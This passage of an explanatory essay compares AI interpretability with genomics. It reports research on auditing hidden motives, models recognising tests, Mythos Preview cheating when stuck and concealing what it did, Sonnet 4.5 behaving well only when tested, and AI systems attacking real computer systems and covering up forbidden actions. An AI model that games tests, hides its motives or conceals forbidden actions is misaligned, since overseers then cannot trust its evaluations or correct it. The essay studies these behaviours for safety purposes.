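Text can score well on this measure without being true or even readable. To keep it readable, the researchers first trained the writing model on summaries by another Claude model. The descriptions still contain many false statements. An NLA's description of a passage about Korean history, for example, included a historical source that the passage never mentioned. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred at several nearby words were more likely to be true.

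One way to test a description of a model's activations is to edit it and see whether the model's behavior changes to match. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a couplet with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and used the difference to steer the model. The model then often ended it with "mouse" or "house" instead, but the steering worked only about half the time.

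In the audit, an AI agent had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting biases in reward models. Agents with an NLA sometimes succeeded without access to any training data, which agents with earlier tools had not reliably done. Adding an NLA also helped agents that could search all the training data. SAEs did not reliably help in either case. But when agents could search only the documents from the first stage of training, which included the invented study, text search alone worked well and adding an NLA did not help. NLAs also did not help agents find significantly more of the model's individual quirks.

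The test was somewhat favorable to NLAs. The researchers trained them at a layer where earlier work had found the concept of reward-model bias, and the output of NLAs trained at a later layer did not include it. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose. The researchers also extended an earlier grading rule to give more credit for evidence from internals, which they thought the old rule undervalued. The result is still a clear success for detection, because the agents found a motive that the model had learned to hide.

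### Unspoken awareness of being tested

Anthropic also used NLAs to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. In one safety test, the model learned that an engineer named Kyle planned to replace it and was having an affair. It did not blackmail him. In one transcript, the model never questioned the scenario in its written reasoning, but the NLA's text included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

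Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how common this was by taking NLA descriptions at 50 random points in each of many transcripts. They counted the model as aware in a transcript if any of the descriptions referred to a test. By this measure, the model was aware in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten it never mentioned being tested. It was also counted as aware in two of 50 ordinary coding sessions with Anthropic staff (4%), both of which were conversations about designing tests.

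The rule flags a transcript if any one of 50 NLA descriptions mentions a test, which makes false alarms more likely. If an NLA wrongly mentioned a test at one point in a thousand, the rule would flag about 5% of transcripts by mistake. Scores just above that level are therefore weak evidence that the model is aware of being tested. Experiments provide stronger evidence. Rewriting test prompts to look more realistic tended to lower the measured awareness, and steering the model toward or away from the idea of being tested changed the measured awareness in the expected direction.

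These results reveal something that the model does not say, but they do not show how often it suspected a test. In the blackmail scenario, the NLA measure was lower than the rate at which the model openly mentioned being tested, so the measure misses some cases. The results also do not show that Opus 4.6 would have blackmailed Kyle if it had thought he was real.

### Tracing odd behavior to its cause

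Other NLA findings explained behavior that had already been observed. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one case, the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka, the only obvious hint of Russian. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a translated English prompt with an answer left in its original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. This explanation is stronger than most because it also led to a correct prediction about the training data.

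In another case, a tool gave Opus 4.6 the wrong answer to a sum, 492, and the model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The NLA suggested that the model had already worked out the sum before using the tool, and an attribution graph supported this.

Case reports like these cannot show how often a method misleads its users, because readers see the leads that worked out but not how many failed. The reports also cannot show that the method was necessary, since someone who noticed the Russian answers might have searched the training data for mismatched languages without it.

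### Two explanations for the same internals

Even a detailed investigation may not establish the cause of a model's behavior. Anthropic's 244-page report on Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, describes several kinds of misbehavior and what researchers found inside the model. In *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (April 2026), Hiranya Peiris, a cosmologist at the University of Cambridge, argues that two different explanations fit those findings. The paper focuses on emotion vectors, which are directions that researchers derived from stories about 171 human emotions.

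When Mythos Preview could not complete a task, its activation along the "desperation" vector rose, then dropped when the model found a way to cheat. In tests, pushing the model toward positive emotions made destructive actions more common, while pushing it toward negative emotions made them rarer. These results could mean that the model has internal states that work like emotions and drive its behavior. Alternatively, the model may be tracking its situation, such as having no options left or a clear path to a goal. People describe those situations in emotional language, so the emotion vectors would reflect them without causing the behavior.

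Peiris favors the second explanation because it covers all the cases with one mechanism. Satisfaction rose when the model presented a wrong proof, which makes sense if the vector tracks the situation of handing in finished work. Earlier experiments on another Claude model found that pushing it toward desperation increased cheating without making its text sound desperate. However, "situation" is a flexible idea, and it is easy to think of one that fits an episode after seeing it. An emotional account can also explain satisfaction over a wrong proof if the model represented the proof as correct.

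A monitor that detects desperation could catch misbehavior driven by emotions, but if situations drive misbehavior, it may miss a model that is calmly hiding something. For the episodes in which Mythos Preview concealed what it had done, Anthropic reported SAE features and text descriptions but not emotion vectors. Peiris proposes measuring the emotion vectors on those episodes. If they stay flat while the features for concealment are active, they are not capturing the concealment.

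One comparison hints at how much the emotion vectors might miss. An SAE feature for unsafe code has a cosine of only about 0.13 with the closest emotion vectors, so any one of them accounts for less than 2% of the feature's squared length. All 171 together could account for considerably more.

### Web agents that invent buttons

*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, November 2026) shows that researchers can predict and correct an error without being able to explain it. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct tasks on live websites, such as finding a particular used car. At each step, the model received a list of the actions available on the page. In 32.6% of 2,071 steps, it chose an action that was not on the list, often trying to type into a search box that did not exist.

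The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the model's activations, to predict these errors before the model had written anything. Given one step that would go wrong and one that would not, the probe correctly ranked the first as more likely to fail 80% of the time on new tasks. Steering the model's activations along a direction from such a probe corrected 85% of the errors but turned 7% of the valid actions into errors. At those rates, the number of errors in 1,000 steps would fall from 326 to about 96.

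However, a small change in how the prompt listed the actions removed much of the steering's effect. The researchers also mostly failed to find the cause of the errors. Adjusting the attention heads and layers that seemed most involved corrected at most 8.9% of the errors, and existing SAEs had no recognizable features that explained them. Activation patching showed that the list of actions mattered, but not what about it caused the errors. In about half of the valid steps, the model had used the same action before, and it could recover the action from its earlier steps even when the researchers corrupted the list.

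Aghzal and colleagues suggest that patching works poorly here because it needs two nearly identical runs. On a live website, one different action leads to a different page, so the runs soon diverge. The study covers one fairly small model and one type of error.

Developers can also catch every one of these errors without looking inside the model. An action is an error exactly when it is missing from the list, so a few lines of code can check each action against the list and prompt the model to try again after an error. The probe can warn slightly earlier, but it is less accurate.

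## How far the genomics comparison applies to AI models

The full record of the web agent's activations did not explain why it invented buttons, much as the full genome sequence did not explain most common diseases. This similarity supports a conclusion about AI only if the two fields faced the same obstacles.

### What the genome corresponds to

The usual comparison matches the genome with a network's weights, so that sequencing someone's DNA is like downloading a model. But a genome also resembles the training setup, which developers choose before the weights exist. As Barez and colleagues put it, developers specify how models learn but not what they learn, and a genome does much the same for a brain.

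The genome is too small to list every connection in the brain. Each of its 3 billion letters is one of four, so it holds 2 bits per letter, or 6 billion bits in all. An adult brain has roughly 100 trillion connections between nerve cells, and recording even one bit for each would take more than 16,000 times the genome's capacity. The genome instead sets up rules for growth and learning, and experience determines much of the remaining detail.

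| In a neural network | If the weights are like a genome | If the weights are like a brain |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and training procedure | Evolution | Genome |
| Training data | Ancestors' environments | A person's experience |
| Weights | Genome | Connections between nerve cells |
| Activations | Gene activity | Firing of nerve cells |

If a model's weights are like a brain, the limited success of genome-based control is poor evidence about what developers can do with a finished model, because geneticists never had the access that AI developers have. A biologist with equivalent access would know the strength of every connection in a living person's brain and be able to record every cell and change any of them. The closest precedents are the wiring diagrams of the worm and the fly, which lack reliable connection strengths.

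The genomics comparison would be better evidence about how hard it is to design a model's training. A genome can attach a response to a signal that arrives in a predictable place, such as a pattern of light on the retina. It probably cannot attach fear directly to the thought of death, because each brain learns that concept for itself, in a place no gene could specify in advance. Developers who want a model to value honesty have the same problem before training starts.

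Newly hatched goslings don't know what their mother looks like, so they evolved to follow the first large moving thing they see, which is usually her. If it is a person, they follow the person. OpenAI's scoring rule for the "Nerdy" personality went wrong in a similar way. It was meant to reward that personality, but it also favored answers that mentioned goblins. Developers have one advantage over a genome because they can inspect the network partway through training and adjust the process.

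Neither comparison settles how much to infer from genomics about AI models, because that depends on what limited geneticists' control of traits. Geneticists could not measure small effects cheaply or safely make many changes to a person, and the traits they cared about had thousands of causes. Of these obstacles, only the large number of causes clearly exists in neural networks too, and nobody knows how much it would have limited control in genomics by itself. In the earlier example with 10,000 equal variants, 35 well-chosen changes moved the trait by a standard deviation, so the number of causes may have mattered less than the difficulty of measuring and changing them.

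### What is easier with a network

A developer can copy a model, change the copy, and give both the same prompt. If both also make the same random choices when generating text, any difference in the output comes from the change. Geneticists have to compare people who also differ at millions of other positions in the genome.

Suppose a change raises some score by 0.02 on average, the increase varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the score itself varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 1. A researcher wants a standard error of 0.005, a quarter of the average effect. The required number of prompts, n, depends on whether the two models receive different prompts or the same ones:

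different prompts: √(2/n) = 0.005, so n = 80,000 for each model

same prompts: 0.02/√n = 0.005, so n = 16

This removes the main reason GWAS need so many people. Heritability also has no meaning for a single model, because it describes differences between individuals. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so what a developer learns about one copy applies to all of them, whereas a doctor has to check whether a result from one group of patients holds for the next.

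Being able to run a model any number of times is less helpful for finding rare behavior. If a behavior occurs on a fraction p of prompts, n random tests all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops below 5% when n reaches about 3/p. Ruling out a behavior that occurs once in a billion prompts, with 95% confidence, would therefore take about 3 billion tests. A service that answers a billion prompts a day would produce this behavior about once a day.

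Developers can also undo edits to a network by deleting the edited copy, and the edits harm nobody while the model stays in the laboratory. A steering experiment can take minutes, while a drug program can take more than a decade to get from a genetic association to a first human trial.

Genetics has no real equivalent of gradients, which a backward pass calculates to show the effect of slightly changing each weight. Testing the weights of an 8-billion-weight model one at a time would take 8 billion runs, while a backward pass covers them all with about twice the computation of one run. Finetuning uses these gradients to adjust the weights, so developers can change a behavior without understanding its mechanism, much as dairy breeders raised milk yields. They can also cause unwanted effects this way. Training GPT-4o on insecure code lowered its error on the code examples, but the gradient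 calculation didn't measure how the model's other answers would change.

Finally, a computer can save every step of the calculation that produces a network's answer from its weights, whereas biologists cannot record the decades of growth between a genome and an adult.

### What is harder with a network

Geneticists look for the causes of a trait they have already chosen, such as height, which is a single number and easy to measure. A language model has no fixed list of traits, and its behavior can change with every prompt, so AI developers also have to worry about behaviors that nobody has named yet. testingthewaters quotes a 2021 paper by Anthropic researchers, who wrote that developers and users routinely discover unknown capabilities "even years after a large model is trained".

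Models that use tools are also harder to predict because their behavior depends partly on things outside them. The weights contain no record of the web pages a model will read in the future, just as the genome contains no record of a person's diet. Prediction errors also build up over a long task. If someone can predict each step correctly 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance of predicting 100 steps in a row is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. In practice, one wrongly predicted step can mean that the model reaches a page the forecast didn't cover.

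If a model works with agents from other companies, its developer has access to the internals of only that model. Even two copies of a fully recorded model can lead each other into situations that neither would have reached alone.

The *BCL11A* enhancer will do the same job in patients born next year, so what geneticists learned about it will remain useful for a very long time. AI companies replace their models within months, and because retraining changes a model's internals, a catalogue of features or neurons for one model does not automatically apply to the next. The goblin habit did carry over from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5, but OpenAI learned this by observing the new model's behavior.

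### What people have inferred from biology

In *The Omnigenic Model As Metaphor For Life*, published on Slate Star Codex, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander suggests that sciences progress slowly when their subject has very many small causes. In his account, genetics recovered when researchers stopped hoping for a shortcut and measured everything. He recommends that other fields stop looking for a single cause and build the best model they can from many. His main example is depression, and he thinks a study linking it to zinc is about as useful as finding one gene for intelligence.

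Alexander also explains why genetics was a fairly easy case. The genome is huge but consists of discrete letters with four possible values, which limits how complicated the problem can get. Genes also influence a person's circumstances far more than circumstances change genes, whereas the causes of depression probably affect one another in many ways. He expected a depression score built from everything measurable to be very expensive and to fail in practice.

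By these standards, neural networks fall in between. Developers already have every weight, so they have no more weights to measure. But activations in one layer change those in the next, and researchers do not agree on the right units of analysis. Some use sparse autoencoder features, while others use neurons or components of the weights.

*Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) set out to apply natural selection to neural networks. The essay first treats circuits as "units of selection", which survive or disappear during training as genes do over generations. It concludes that this picture assumes an answer to the hard question of what exactly counts as a circuit, and that its predictions depend on that answer. Biologists had an easier start, since DNA is physically divided into letters and cells copy it letter by letter.

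In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Boston University, argues that researchers must study a model's training to understand why it works as it does, just as biologists must study an organism's evolutionary history. Some of what researchers find in a finished network may be left over from an earlier stage of training rather than something the network needs. For example, image classifiers often contain neurons that respond to only one class, such as cats, but when researchers prevented such neurons from developing during training, the network's performance improved.

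Saphra thinks switching off parts of a finished model can mislead for a related reason. If removing a neuron ruins the model's French, the neuron may be part of how the model handles French, or it may interact strongly with many other parts. Training records offer another check, because a structure and the ability it supports should appear at about the same time. In one type of language model, an internal structure formed first, and the model then quickly got much better at difficult grammar. This timing is some evidence that the structure supports the grammatical ability, although a third change could have caused both.

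Saphra also compares many training runs that differ only in their random starting point, as she and her colleagues did with the 270 networks that learned to match parentheses. This approach is closer to genetics than most work on networks because it involves studying a population. Such comparisons are rarely possible with large models. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that companies seldom share versions from partway through training, and that access to more than one run is even rarer.

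The final weights completely determine a model's outputs, so its training history adds no further information about them. But that history can help people choose between two descriptions that fit the finished model equally well and predict different outputs for new inputs.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott were more pessimistic in a 2025 article, arguing that AI models are complex systems, like brains or the weather, and that such systems rarely reduce to a mechanism simple enough for a person to follow. They want researchers to start from large-scale patterns in a model's activations and work downward. Persona vectors are an example of this approach. Evidence from biology only partly supports it. Breeders succeeded by working with whole animals, but the sickle cell treatment came from tracing the control of one gene down to a short stretch of DNA.

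### How the two fields changed course

When candidate-gene findings failed to replicate, geneticists turned to genome-wide scans and polygenic scores, and judged the scores by how well they predicted traits in new people. Predictions became much more accurate, but most treatments still came from work on single genes.

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to working directly on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). One reason was its experience with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The team spent much of 2024 on them, partly on reducing their reconstruction error for a given number of active features. It learned little from this about whether SAEs were useful, because nobody knew how small the error had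 to be.

The team learned more when it tried to use SAEs for practical tasks. It had predicted that a classifier built from a few interpretable features would perform better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary one, but this was mostly false. SAEs also worked poorly for removing specific knowledge from models. Nanda and colleagues now recommend that every project have a proxy task, an objective test whose results would show progress toward the final goal.

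Their main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behavior, in which the rate had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become better at recognizing tests and behaved well during them. When Lindsey's team subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. The rate in ordinary use could be higher or lower than that, but the 0% was clearly misleading. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) stressed that plain steering had worked better here than more complex methods.

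Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, once hoped for much more. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him for a podcast, he now thinks the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead". The team is more cautious in its post, where it acknowledges that complete reverse-engineering might still succeed with more time and investment, and does not ask others to stop working on it.

Anthropic's team announced a similar change on December 3, 2026. Lindsey wrote that the team now favors research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with more basic work on how models think and generalize. DeepMind's team had emphasized disappointing methods, but Lindsey first cites changes in the models, which increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their text reveals less. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving problems this way than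 earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Anthropic investigated several incidents in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, but it "could not identify a single root cause". Its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. Anthropic did find that biased reasoning had become less common in its newer models, and it suspects that changes to training are responsible. Distributed causation would explain the failure to find a single cause, but so would inadequate investigative tools.

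*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post criticizing the pragmatic approach, argues that work on internals takes more resources than methods that ignore them but is judged by the same measures. It concludes that projects survive if they score well, whether or not they improve anyone's understanding. The post says natural language autoencoders fail on both performance and understanding, because their descriptions can be false and nobody can trace which part of an activation produced them. That judgment is too harsh, since these descriptions helped Anthropic's auditing agents find a hidden motive.

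Another reply, *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, asks how researchers would notice that a proxy task had stopped tracking the real goal. In the Sonnet 4.5 case, the safety tests were themselves a proxy that had stopped working. Anthropic noticed because a score of 0% was implausibly good, but it might have mistaken a misleading fall from 8% to 5% for progress.

The broadest objection came from a researcher commenting on DeepMind's post, who argued that the most important discoveries come from curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. Others answered that most progress comes from small improvements, which could substantially reduce the risks from AI. Hendrycks thanked Nanda for changing course openly but called the outcome "entirely foreseeable".

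The best scientific reason to continue the ambitious program is that its difficulty may have been overestimated. If Cammarata is right that a network's own neurons are readable, researchers can skip the SAEs that disappointed DeepMind's team, and AI agents can test huge numbers of explanations of neurons. However, better access to a network's parts has not yet led to better predictions of its behavior. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents tools for reading a model's activations and asked them to predict how edits to a prompt would affect the model's behavior. These agents did no better than agents that had only read the transcript.

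In both pragmatic interpretability and polygenic scoring, researchers gave up on simple mechanisms in favor of measurable results. But a polygenic score includes as many causes as possible, while Anthropic's correction to the Sonnet 4.5 tests used a single direction. Alexander's advice to measure everything is closer to Cammarata's plan. The history of genetics therefore gives no reason to prefer one research program over the other.

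### Which lessons carry over

In AI models, as in genomics, a feature that predicts a trait may not control it. Complete access does not change this, because two things can be correlated without one causing the other. A marker in a polygenic score can predict height without affecting it, and the attention pattern in the parentheses networks predicted which rule a network followed without causing it. AI developers can at least test a suspected cause quickly by changing it.

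Studies of AI models can go wrong in the same way as the candidate-gene studies. Testing exact copies of a model removes much of the noise from an experiment, but the results can still mislead if a researcher reports only the most striking of many. Geneticists dealt with this problem by both setting strict thresholds and repeating their findings in new samples, which few studies of neural networks do.

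Researchers who work on AI models mostly avoid the need for enormous samples and the long delays before testing a treatment that geneticists face. The slow progress of genetic medicine is therefore a poor guide to how quickly researchers will learn to control AI models. Genomics provides one clear case of experts expecting too much from complete access, but a single case cannot show how common that mistake is.

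Adding up separate genetic effects works well for the small natural differences between similar people, but this may not carry over to AI models either. Developers often want larger changes, and in the networks trained on gene activity, adding up the separate effects of components predicted their combined effect poorly. Breeders faced the same uncertainty whenever they pushed a trait beyond its old range, so they made small changes and measured the animals again in each generation. AI developers can take such steps far more quickly, but they will notice side effects only in the behaviors they measure.
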